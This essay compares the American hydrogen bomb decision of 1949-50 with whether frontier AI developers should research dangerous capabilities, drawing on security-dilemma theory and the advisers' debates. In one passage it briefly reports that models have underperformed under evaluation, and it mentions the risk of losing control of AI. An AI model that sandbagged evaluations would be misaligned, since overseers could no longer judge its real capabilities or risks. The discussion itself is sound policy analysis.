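# Whether to Research Dangerous Capabilities Before Rivals Do, in Weapons and in AI

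## The question and what is needed to follow it

In the autumn of 1949, the US government's military leaders and scientific advisers disagreed about whether to find out if a hydrogen bomb was possible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that there was an "imperative necessity of determining the feasibility" of such an explosion. Most of the General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought mankind would be far better off without a demonstration that it would work.

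A government or company faces the choice of whether to research a dangerous capability whenever it suspects that the capability is within reach and that a rival may reach it first. A dangerous capability is something a weapon or an AI system can do that could cause harm on a very large scale. Governments faced this choice over the atomic bomb in wartime and over biological weapons, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, face it now. Feasibility research is work to learn whether a capability is possible, short of any decision to produce or use it. This research can itself create the capability, show the rival that it works, or give both sides a reason to race, even though it looks like the cautious course. If a government or company doesn't do the research, its first solid evidence that the capability is possible may be the rival's weapon.

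### Bombs and models

A fission bomb, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Nuclear Fission* describes how a neutron strikes a nucleus and breaks it into fragments, releasing new neutrons that can strike further nuclei. In fusion, two light nuclei merge into one heavier nucleus. The product has slightly less mass than the original two combined, and the lost mass becomes energy. Fusion powers the Sun and other stars, according to the department's *DOE Explains...Fusion Reactions*.

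Light nuclei repel one another and merge only at enormous temperatures. American physicists therefore proposed a weapon, called the Super, that would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Nobody in 1949 knew whether the deuterium would ignite. If it did, the General Advisory Committee saw no limit to the explosion except the difficulty of carrying the bomb, because deuterium was cheap and one could always add more. The committee estimated that a bomb an aircraft could carry would have some hundreds of times the explosive effect of the fission bombs of the day and cause damage over hundreds of square miles.

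AI models acquire their abilities through training, rather than from developers writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the method. Developers set up a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") whenever the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected material and reward the outputs they want. They usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then keep it for internal use or release it. By early 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

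Some of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems play the adversary and look for weaknesses. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to, and in some experiments models have done worse under evaluation than they could.

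The physicists of 1949 knew which capability they were asking about but doubted that they could achieve it. A frontier developer, by contrast, can be fairly confident that its next large training run will produce a more capable model, but it cannot always predict what the model will be able to do. So a company may unintentionally carry out feasibility research on a dangerous capability while making a better product.

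### Levels of inquiry

Researchers can learn about a dangerous capability in varying depth, and each level of knowledge has different downsides. The work usually moves from paper study to partial experiment, then to full demonstration, and finally to production.

Paper study means theory, calculation and forecasting. It can show at little expense that an idea won't work, or how bad the consequences would be if it did. For the Super, the General Advisory Committee wanted further theoretical work to reduce "very great uncertainties" about how the weapon would behave. In AI, the closest equivalents are forecasting and threat modelling, a structured way of mapping how a harm might occur. Paper study brings the capability only a little closer, because a team that has spent a year on calculations has built nothing but does know which designs look promising, as does anyone who reads its files.

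A partial experiment tests one link of the chain. In May 1951 an American test called Greenhouse George used a fission explosion to set off the first fusion humans had ever caused, though the device was not yet a full hydrogen bomb. Getting one link to work teaches the researchers something and also gives them part of the weapon. Even preparations made for other purposes can help build it. The committee expected the Super to need tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen, and in the same 1949 report it recommended a project to produce neutrons, with tritium among the possible products. Its members had other uses in mind, and the majority wanted the Commission and its contractors to understand that the new reactors were not a step toward the Super, but the reactors could still have made tritium for it. With AI, a partial experiment might be a trial on a smaller or older model, or a test of one step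 in a dangerous task.

A full demonstration is a working example that proves the capability is possible. The United States gave one for the hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, when it exploded Ivy Mike with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT. A demonstration on that scale is hard to keep secret. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote the committee's minority opinion, thought it highly probable that available physical means could detect another country's progress toward a test.

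Production comes last, and it raises questions of cost, numbers and delivery that a demonstration leaves open. Mike was large and complex, and American engineers still had to turn it into something an aircraft could carry. They built a few emergency weapons based on its design without testing them. In 1954, a successful test of another design made Mike's obsolete.

With AI, there is almost no gap between demonstrating a capability and possessing it. A bomb test destroys the bomb, but a trained model remains afterward as a file of weights that its owner can copy and use inside the company the same day. If the owner publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The gap that remains consists mostly of the developer's own rules and security.

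Feasibility research covers the stages before production. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treated it as work that could be finished before considering what the weapon was for. The General Advisory Committee thought this was impossible for the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, because nobody could explore it without developing and testing it.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks and possible remedies emerges slowly. Governments that act early may impose ineffective or harmful measures that could be hard to undo, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. The dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. Several developers faced a version of it in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because they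 could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

In this version of the problem, a person who waits will at least know more next year, because researchers will have published more and more incidents will have occurred. The only worry is that next year may be too late.

The question is harder when the only way to get the missing evidence is to build the thing. The committee believed this was true of the Super. Its members saw no experiment short of an actual test that would add much to confidence that a given model would or would not work, and they thought more theory would be useful but "could not be decisive". Under those conditions, a government that waits learns little unless a rival runs the test.

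It is also harder to prove that a hydrogen bomb is impossible than to prove that it is possible, because one successful test is enough to prove it possible, while a failed test rules out only one design. The General Advisory Committee warned that it might take many tests to arrive at a workable model, or to establish beyond reasonable doubt that there was none. A government that tried to build the bomb in the hope of finding it impossible might therefore have to fail many times before it was reassured, and by then it would have learned a good deal about bomb-making. The committee also gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, so a government that investigated in earnest would probably end up with a hydrogen bomb.

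AI falls between the two forms. Each model gives some evidence about the next one, whereas the physicists of 1949 could not get such evidence from ordinary fission bombs. But new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and to that extent every large training run raises the harder form again.

### The security dilemma

The rival is making the same calculation. In January 1950, the month President Truman ordered work on thermonuclear weapons to continue, the journal *World Politics* published Herz (1950), *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Herz argued that groups with no common authority above them seek power in order to be safe, which makes other groups less safe and leads them to prepare for the worst. This can happen even if no group intends harm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder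 can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. A navy large enough to protect a country's own shipping can also raid another country's coast.

Jervis used two simple games to show how states can miss an outcome that both would prefer. In each game, each side either holds back or goes ahead. The games differ only in how "we" rank the four results, with 1 as the best, and the other side ranks them the same way from its own position.

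| Result | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| We go ahead, they hold back | 2 | 1 |
| Both go ahead | 3 | 3 |
| We hold back, they go ahead | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, both sides like mutual restraint best and will keep to it as long as each trusts the other, but fear of holding back alone is enough to end it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so in a single round both go ahead and get their third choice when they could have had their second. Restraint is easier when the game is repeated or when one large gamble is split into a series of small ones. Both are hard to arrange in research on a weapon that might prove decisive, because a side that trusts wrongly may not get another round.

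How much people fear the bottom row depends on whether they think they could survive it. The hydrogen bomb is one of Jervis's examples. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to live with a Soviet lead, and its advocates did not. People also leave rows out. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and concluded in favour of building. He never considered the case in which neither built, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

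A statesman who knows that his own intentions are peaceful easily assumes that his rival knows it too, and then mistakes the rival's alarm for proof of guilt. In 1949, a senator suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a would-be aggressor need fear the NATO treaty. Acheson agreed and cited the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them.

Some rivals are aggressive, though, and restraint toward them is dangerous. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, gives the example of Nazi Germany, which was willing to risk its own survival to reshape the world. A rival's behaviour alone seldom shows whether it is aggressive, since fear and ambition can produce the same arms programme. Historians still disagree about the Cold War even with access to the archives. Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up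 expansion in return for safety, but new technology or a shift in power makes safety unattainable even if they understand each other better.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect the AI dilemma between the United States and China to be intense if it takes hold, because some people believe that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than human beings) could dominate all the others. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. Two of the dangers that worry Rendall and colleagues, being overtaken and stumbling into war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, that people lose control of the AI itself, has no counterpart in the hydrogen bomb. Leaders who took it seriously might rank "both go ahead" below even "we hold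 back, they go ahead", which would turn the game into what Jervis calls Chicken. Chicken is not obviously safer, because each side gains by convincing the other that it will never give way.

Research into a dangerous capability can alarm a rival, show it that the capability is possible, or produce results that the rival gets hold of. The spur effect is the total increase in a rival's effort or success that one's own research causes, by whatever route.

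### What a decision-maker has to answer

1. Whose advice should one take, and how far should one trust it?
2. How much can one learn without building the weapon, or by testing the AI models that already exist?
3. How far has the rival got?
4. What would it cost to come second?
5. What will one's own research do to the rival, through alarm, example or leaks?
6. Given all that, does going ahead carry more risk than holding back?
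7. If one holds back, is it from everything or only from some kinds of research, and is it whatever the rival does or only for as long as the rival does too?
8. Does a defensive purpose justify making the very thing one fears?

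## The American decision on the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces American interest in a hydrogen bomb to a lunch in early 1942, when the physicists Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed the idea. Teller later led theoretical work on the weapon, known as the Super, at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. By February 1944, people there feared that the deuterium fuel would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Tritium would lower the temperature needed, but it was extremely difficult to make. The laboratory's leaders gave the Super a low priority until the war was over.

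Few of the scientists held the same opinion of the hydrogen bomb throughout. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super, as it was known, during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported it again by early 1947. James Conant, the chemist who was president of Harvard, had doubts but also backed the Atomic Energy Commission's work on the weapon until September 1949. Galison and Bernstein think historians relied too much on the transcripts of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, and so imagined two fixed camps. The United States already had a research effort in 1949, and several people who had approved of that research soon opposed the bomb. The question that autumn was whether to expand the effort greatly.

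### From the Soviet test to the advisers' weekend

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Americans were already alarmed. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) cites as background the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the blockade of Berlin, both in 1948, and the Communist capture of Peking early in 1949.

On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to his colleagues that it was time for a "quantum jump". He wanted an intensive effort on the Super, with as much money and talent, if necessary, as the first atomic bomb had taken. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, quotes the memorandum in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books and calls it the first recorded recommendation of its kind. In his *Letter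 to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss wrote that he believed his memorandum had started the whole discussion.

Teller and two other physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, were soon making a similar argument. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, joined them, and by mid-October they were pressing the case in the Pentagon. Strauss also spoke to an old friend, Sidney Souers, Truman's senior assistant on national security. Truman encouraged Strauss, through Souers, to bring the matter forward for an early decision.

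The proposal went to the General Advisory Committee at Strauss's own request. The Commission had almost always followed the committee's advice on technical questions. The committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October and heard from the State Department, the Commission's intelligence staff and several military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The General Advisory Committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the first part of its report, it asked the Commission to study how to produce more fissionable material, at high priority, and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its own explosion. But it rejected the "all-out" effort to build the Super that the Commission had asked about. All eight members present hoped that the weapon could be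 avoided, were reluctant to see the United States take the initiative, and thought it wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort at that moment.

They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce it. They argued that its purpose would be to devastate a vast area at one blow, so using it would mean deciding to slaughter very large numbers of civilians. They also feared that the radioactivity from even a few such bombs might have global effects. In their view, an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from making its own hydrogen bomb, and if Soviet forces ever used one, the United States could reply with comparable effect from its large stock of atomic bombs.

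The six also hoped that American restraint would set an example and place some limit on the totality of war. Secretary of State Dean Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they expected the Soviet Union to follow the example. Bundy, who admired both men, concedes that neither ever gave a solid reason. But their argument about retaliation did not depend on that hope. If atomic bombs could already do enough damage to deter Moscow, the United States could safely hold back even if Moscow did not. Their opponents most needed to refute this claim.

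The other two members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used harsher language than the majority, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but their policy was less absolute. They wanted Truman to declare that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other nations to pledge not to build the bomb. They thought the United States could police this pledge by detecting tests. The committee described their position as a commitment that would depend on the Soviet reply. Galison and Bernstein report that Fermi had reluctantly concluded that America would have to develop the Super if the Soviet Union did. The six in the majority thus favoured unilateral restraint, which means holding back whatever the rival does, while Fermi and Rabi favoured conditional restraint, which means holding back for as long as the rival does too.

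Only the eight members present were unanimous. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he disliked the prospect of a huge American effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should do without one.

### A divided Commission

The committee only advised. The five commissioners had to make a recommendation of their own, and on 9 November their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). The Commission normally decided for itself which weapons to improve or develop, but the commissioners thought the Super too destructive, and its consequences too far-reaching, for that. They could not agree on what Truman should do, but they did agree on a list of premises, among them these:

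- There was a better than even chance that the bomb would work, and it would probably take at least three years to develop.
- Probably no test would settle the matter short of making a bomb.
- The Russians knew the ideas and could probably build one in about the same time as the Americans.
- The United States would have to act vigorously at once to be reasonably sure of having the bomb as soon as a determined Soviet Union.
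- If both countries went ahead, the arms race between them would intensify in a new way.
- By 1956, Supers might not let the United States destroy much more territory than it could with fission bombs made from the same effort.

The odds matched the General Advisory Committee's estimate for a five-year effort, and by January the State Department wrote of "at least a 50-50 chance". People on both sides of the argument thought the bomb was possible, but none claimed to know that it would work. The advisers were a little more hopeful than the commissioners about the Soviet Union, since the committee's six-member majority thought the Russians were by no means certain to have a Super within a decade.

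Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, a physicist, recommended against developing the bomb "at this time" and wanted Truman to announce the decision publicly. They had signed the statement that only vigorous action would keep pace with a determined Soviet effort, so they knew their advice might leave the country second. Lilienthal did not think this would matter much, because he believed a Super could not do significantly more damage to Russia than atomic bombs could. Smyth doubted that Supers would give the United States a military advantage even if the Russians had them. He also thought a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, and he asked for an early review. But he did not want Truman to name the Soviet actions that might change the decision, because he did not want negotiations to take place under the threat of a Super.

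Strauss and Gordon Dean, a lawyer, wanted to use the possibility of the bomb to open secret talks with Moscow on controlling weapons of mass destruction. If the talks failed, or if the government saw no early chance for them, they thought the United States should develop the bomb, provided the Defense Department agreed, and say so publicly. In his separate statement, Dean argued that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, shake Western Europe's confidence and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He also objected to giving up a weapon about which the government still knew so little. This is the usual argument for feasibility research, and it has force where research can be kept separate from building. But Dean had just signed a document based on the premise that the two probably could not be kept separate in this case.

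### The Joint Chiefs and the senator

On 19 November, with the Commission split three to two, Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him as a Special Committee of the National Security Council.

Four days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Johnson the memorandum that called it imperative to determine whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. They argued that the country needed the answer to plan its defence, prepare for retaliation and direct its research. If the weapon worked, they wrote, it might deter war, it would add flexibility to offensive planning, and a number of Supers could replace a greater number of fission bombs. They held that these advantages decisively outweighed any social, psychological or moral objection to the research. They also expected that other countries could develop the bomb whatever the United States did.

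The Joint Chiefs' first conclusion was that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to have it. On that view, if research showed that the bomb would work, it would also show that the Soviet Union could have it too, so the United States would have to build it. The Chiefs had therefore decided, before the feasibility study began, that the United States should build the bomb if it could. Even so, they did not ask for everything the bomb's enthusiasts wanted. Bundy describes their position as a clear determination to be second to none, without a "crash program".

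McMahon wanted an all-out programme. With William Borden's help, he wrote a letter of about 5,000 words and sent it straight to the president. In McMahon's letter to President Truman (1949), he called the choice one of the gravest any president had faced. According to R. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman told his staff that they would answer "in due course", after making up their own minds (Foreign Service Journal, 1969).

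By the end of November, then, Truman could have had all of the following advice.

| Who | What they recommended | If the Soviet Union would not hold back |
|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, majority of six | Never produce the bomb | Rely on atomic bombs for reprisal |
| Fermi and Rabi | Declare the programme wrong and invite a joint pledge | The American commitment lapses; atomic bombs suffice for retaliation meanwhile |
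| Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Do not develop it at this time, and announce the decision | Rely on atomic bombs (Lilienthal); review the decision early (Smyth) |
| Dean and Strauss | Seek secret talks on control first | Develop it, if the Defense Department agrees |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Determine whether it is feasible | Possess it too |

The two sides were closer than they appear in the table. Fermi, Rabi, Dean and Strauss all wanted to approach Moscow before the United States committed itself, and all four could accept an American bomb if the approach failed. They disagreed about whether to approach Moscow publicly or secretly and whether to condemn the weapon first, and nobody brought the four together on the points they agreed on.

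### A debate behind closed doors

Most people who might have followed the debate did not know about it. Truman insisted on keeping even its existence secret, and everyone involved accepted this in principle. When a senator mentioned the bomb on television on 1 November, officials worried that the press would report it, but nearly three weeks passed before a newspaper did.

Officials also withheld facts from one another. George Kennan, then head of the State Department's policy planning staff, was Acheson's senior adviser on the policy side of the question. According to Bundy, Kennan never knew, and never asked, how many fission bombs the United States had, how many it could make in the years before anyone could have a Super, or how powerful they were. The argument over the Super depended on whether the existing stockpile was enough. The three commissioners who opposed the bomb and the majority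 of the General Advisory Committee thought it was, but Kennan could not judge whether they were right. The Commission's staff knew about the bombs but could not find out what the military would use a Super for, and the Pentagon answered their questions slowly.

The commissioners had argued for openness. They told Truman that public discussion would give away no secrets because the general principles were already well known, and that neither a large programme nor a decision against one could stay hidden for long. They warned that if he did not give the public the essential facts, people would get them from leaks and inflammatory speeches. The Joint Chiefs, by contrast, wanted even a finding about feasibility to be a military secret of the highest classification.

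Secrecy constrained opponents of the hydrogen bomb more than its supporters. The General Advisory Committee's members obeyed an order to keep their recommendations completely secret, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the bomb's supporters. As far as the records show, nobody asked him or Fermi to explain their proposal further. McMahon, as chairman of the congressional committee, and Strauss, as a commissioner, were both entitled to know the secret, so they could press the case for the bomb in the Pentagon and the White House without breaking any rule. Strauss also worked to strengthen the resolve of Johnson, who was under orders to cut military spending and worried about the cost of a thermonuclear programme.

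The press began to cover the debate in some depth in mid-January, with articles by Joseph and Stewart Alsop and then James Reston. Truman was furious with the Alsops. On 19 January he sent word to Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense" and that he hoped for a report soon, because public discussion was spreading. He wanted to act before anyone could force him to. McMahon had been hinting that Congress might react badly if it did not get a crash programme, and Truman and Acheson by then had more critics on the right than on the left.

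It is far from certain that a public debate would have gone against the bomb. With China newly Communist and Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, convicted that January of lying about his Soviet contacts, the public might well have wanted to go further than Truman did. Bundy himself ranks secrecy below distrust of the Soviet Union as a cause of the outcome. But secrecy clearly limited the time and range of the deliberations. Truman needed an answer in January, however far the staff had got with the question, and only the people already involved could improve it. His aide Admiral Robert Dennison had suggested giving the three-man committee a working staff of the calibre of Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant. The committee instead got agency officials who kept to their agencies' agendas.

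Bundy understates how much scientists outside the deliberations objected when he writes that nobody audibly complained about how Truman had made the decision. Galison and Bernstein report that many scientists lamented the secrecy and the closed process, and that some refused to work on the project.

### "Determine the technical feasibility"

The three-man committee met only twice. At the first meeting, on 22 December, Johnson and Lilienthal clashed so badly that Acheson decided to go back and forth between them until he had something both could sign.

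Acheson had to choose between two arguments within the State Department. Kennan made one of them in a 128-page memorandum, urging him not to let the thermonuclear programme proceed until the government had settled what nuclear weapons were for. Kennan favoured keeping them only for deterrence and retaliation, and he doubted that the Soviet Union would develop the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. Arneson dates the memorandum to 15 December, while Bundy says it did not reach Acheson until after Truman had decided. Either way, Acheson rejected the argument. Four years later, Kennan said that he might have been wrong about the Soviet Union.

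Acheson asked Paul Nitze, who was about to take over Kennan's job, for a critique. Arneson summarises Nitze's argument in five steps:

1. If tests showed that the bomb could not work, the world would probably be better off, but only extensive tests could show it.
2. If the bomb looked likely to work, the United States would have to assume that the Soviet Union was working on it.
3. American work would in all probability speed up the Soviet effort.
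4. For reasons of strategy and foreign policy, the United States could not let the Soviet Union get ahead.
5. The United States should therefore test whether the bomb was feasible.

Nitze conceded more than most advocates did, accepting the spur effect, his third step, as a drawback. His argument depends on the fourth step, which supports more than he used it to show. If the United States had to run the test because it could not let the Soviet Union get ahead, then a successful test would oblige it to build the weapon for the same reason. Nitze's first step starts from the same need for testing that had led the General Advisory Committee to advise against the project.

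Arneson then drafted the paper that Acheson put before the committee. It offered three courses: an accelerated programme to determine feasibility, research at the present rate, or a moratorium. Arneson left out the "all-out" effort that the General Advisory Committee had been asked about in October because, he wrote, it appeared by then to have no advocates. He judged that an accelerated programme could go ahead without much harm to the output of fission bombs. He expected negotiations with Moscow to take a year and a half to two years, and thought a pause that long would make the Soviet Union more likely to get the bomb first. He also thought a pledge would not be worth having without inspection, which Moscow would not accept. He did not consider whether the United States could rely on detecting a Soviet test, as Fermi and Rabi had proposed and as the commissioners believed it could.

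In the draft, Arneson also considered whether a decision to investigate would prejudge the decision to build. He wrote that if a test succeeded, the pressure to produce and stockpile the weapons would be "virtually irresistible". In the committee's final version, which the National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes, the pressure "will be greatly increased". Even with this softer wording, the committee acknowledged that a feasibility study would leave the later choice less free.

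In a second, more important change, Bundy reports, Acheson satisfied Johnson by removing a paragraph that explicitly reserved the decision on development for later. To satisfy Lilienthal, he added a general review of the country's military and diplomatic policy, which Lilienthal hoped to use to block immediate action. Both men could now sign, but the paper warned that a successful test would push the government toward production, and it no longer contained the provision that would have made officials pause and reconsider. Acheson recognised that any major effort to determine feasibility strongly implied that weapons would promptly follow.

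On 27 January a British diplomat, Sir Derek Hoyar-Millar, told the State Department that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had worked at Los Alamos and had taken part in the 1946 discussions of the hydrogen bomb. Arneson recalled that everyone had the news in mind when the committee met for the second time, at eleven o'clock on 31 January, but that it was not the main consideration. Lilienthal pleaded one last time for rethinking the nation's whole military posture, and then signed. At half past twelve the three men walked to the White House.

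Their meeting with Truman lasted seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his regrets, but Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded. "In that case," Truman said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." Bundy takes these words from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard them from Acheson almost immediately afterward. Truman approved the recommendations without reading the analysis behind them.

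Answering Truman's question did not settle the matter, because even the commissioners who opposed the bomb had agreed that the Russians could probably build it. The two sides disagreed about whether a Soviet Super would endanger the United States, given its large and growing stock of atomic bombs. Nobody raised that issue in the seven-minute meeting.

### From feasibility to production

In his letter to Lilienthal (1950), Truman directed the Commission to determine the technical feasibility of a thermonuclear weapon, at a scale and pace that it would set jointly with the Department of Defense. He also forbade further official publicity without his approval. In the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), released the same day, he told the public only that he had directed the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. Readers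 of the statement might have thought that work would continue at the existing rate, when he had in fact ordered an accelerated programme. But the *New York Times* headline the next morning announced that Truman had ordered the hydrogen bomb built.

Truman's order went beyond a feasibility study. Two years later, in the memorandum *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Acting Secretary of Defense Foster reminded his colleagues that Truman's letter had also called for the necessary ordnance and a programme of carriers to proceed at the same time. Studying whether deuterium would ignite did not require aircraft, so the government was already preparing to deliver a weapon whose feasibility was officially still in question.

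Johnson and the Joint Chiefs soon pressed for all-out development, factories for producing the bomb in quantity, and the means to deliver it. The Special Committee reported on 9 March that Los Alamos was already working as fast as it could toward a first test in the spring of 1952 and that no known step would bring the test forward. Truman could do little more for feasibility research, so he turned to production. In a secret order that month, he declared the work "of the highest urgency" and told the Commission to plan for making the bombs in quantity. The Commission later built five reactors at Savannah River to produce plutonium and tritium.

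The distinction between finding out whether a hydrogen bomb could be built and building one lasted less than six weeks. The committee had predicted that a successful test would create pressure to produce the weapon. But Truman ordered planning for production two years before the scheduled test, when physicists still had no design that worked. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had not yet found the idea behind the design that eventually succeeded.

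### Whether Truman chose

The best-known interpretation of this history is the political scientist Warner Schilling's 1961 article, *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*. Schilling argued that Truman and his advisers looked for the step that would close off the fewest alternatives and that every faction could accept. An order to determine whether the bomb was feasible suited them because it postponed the harder questions of whether to produce it, how far to rely on nuclear weapons, and what to offer the Soviet Union.

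The drafting history fits this well. Johnson got the programme without a reservation, Lilienthal got a review of policy, and neither had to accept that he had lost. Schilling later returned to the subject in a book, *Super Bomb* (Young and Schilling, 2019), which draws on interviews with more than sixty of the people involved and again presents the episode as a bureaucratic struggle between organisations.

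There are two good objections to Schilling's account, and the first concerns Truman himself. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in the Foreign Service Journal (1983) that Truman's own inclinations had made the decision virtually inevitable. The dates support him. Twelve days before the committee reported, Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs made sense, and in the meeting he showed no sign of trying to keep his options open. Schilling's account fits Truman's advisers better, since they needed the careful wording to agree on a paper.

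The other objection is that the order did close off important alternatives. Smyth had told Truman in November that a negative decision was the easier one to reverse. In Schilling's account, Truman thought the same of a limited positive decision. A government can reverse either decision later, but not all of its effects. If it holds back, it loses time and may come second to a rival that has used that time well. If it goes ahead, it cannot make the bomb unknown again, or reach an agreement that depends on nobody yet having one. Truman's order protected the country against the loss of time and accepted the other risk, which nobody had presented to him. Bundy thinks Truman decided correctly on the evidence he had, but faults the process because Truman saw only a choice between racing and renouncing, when a mutual agreement not to test was also possible. Bundy accepts York's later finding that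 the United States had time to spare, though he doubts that any president could have survived politically if he had used it.

The order left little room to change course later. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, worried that the first full test would destroy the last chance of keeping hydrogen bombs out of the world. He followed the secrecy rules and argued his case in private, eventually to Acheson. Acheson would not try to change the plan because he thought the programme, which now had technical success and political support, had too much momentum to stop.

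## Choosing advisers and judging their advice

Advisers have the most influence before a programme gathers the momentum that defeated Vannevar Bush, while a leader is still deciding whether to begin. By then, someone has usually settled who the advisers are, what they may discuss, who will hear them and how many options they must offer.

### Setting up the advice

A leader can ask advisers only whether a capability is possible and what it would take, or can also ask whether the country should want it. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee answered both questions about the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer later testified that the committee could have written a narrower report (reprinted in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). It could have described the state of the work, recommended clearing away the "fog" as fast as possible, and left the question of whether the bomb was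 desirable to people who knew more about military and political matters. He said the members didn't do this partly because they simply wrote what they thought, and partly because they felt that arguing against the bomb might be the only way to make the government think properly about whether to build it.

The second reason is a good one, because a purely technical remit is safe only if somebody else will take up the wider question. Truman spent seven minutes on it in January 1950. But when advisers answer both questions in one document, readers who dislike the moral conclusion may also distrust the technical estimate.

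Choosing members is also hard, because the people who know most about a piece of research are often those who would do it. Teller understood the Super as well as anyone, and he later lobbied successfully for a new national weapons laboratory, as Galison and Bernstein report. Outsiders have less to gain, but they may not see the evidence. In 1953 Oppenheimer complained that Ernest Lawrence and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, were publicly doubting the government's conclusions about Soviet atomic weapons without access to the intelligence behind them. The US biosecurity board and the outside reviewers of AI companies' risk reports face the same trade-off.

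A government must also decide what to do with advisers it has overruled. After Truman's decision, Conant told Oppenheimer that Acheson did not want either of them to resign from the committee, because that would reopen a settled debate. Later in 1950, Oppenheimer offered to give up the chairmanship. He told the 1954 hearing that once a man is overruled on something important, "his word is not as useful as it was before". But he had stayed on after making the offer, and the government later held his lack of enthusiasm against him.

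Secret proceedings let advisers use classified evidence and speak bluntly, but open ones let other people correct them. In a 1953 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Oppenheimer proposed a way to decide what to keep secret and what to make public. The essay is quoted in the online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, which shares its title with Polenberg's book. He accepted that some atomic information had to stay secret, but he wanted the public to know roughly how many weapons the country had, what they would probably do, and where the enemy stood. Citizens need those facts to judge the policy, and publishing them would help an enemy little. Even George Kennan had lacked some of them in 1949.

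The last choice is whether to ask for one recommendation or several options. A single agreed paper is easy to act on, but in negotiating it, advisers may have removed the disagreement that the leader most needed to see. A list of options can also leave out something important. Arneson's draft for Acheson offered three courses, but not the agreement that Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

### What went wrong in 1949

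In his essay for The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy blames several things for this, including what he calls polarisation, in which people decide they are enemies and their enmity begins to govern how they approach the decision. He thinks it happened to Oppenheimer first. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer still thought exploring the Super was unavoidable, but less than ten days later he joined in opposing any development of it. Bundy suspects that disgust at the lobbying by Teller, Lawrence and Strauss had pushed him to change his position.

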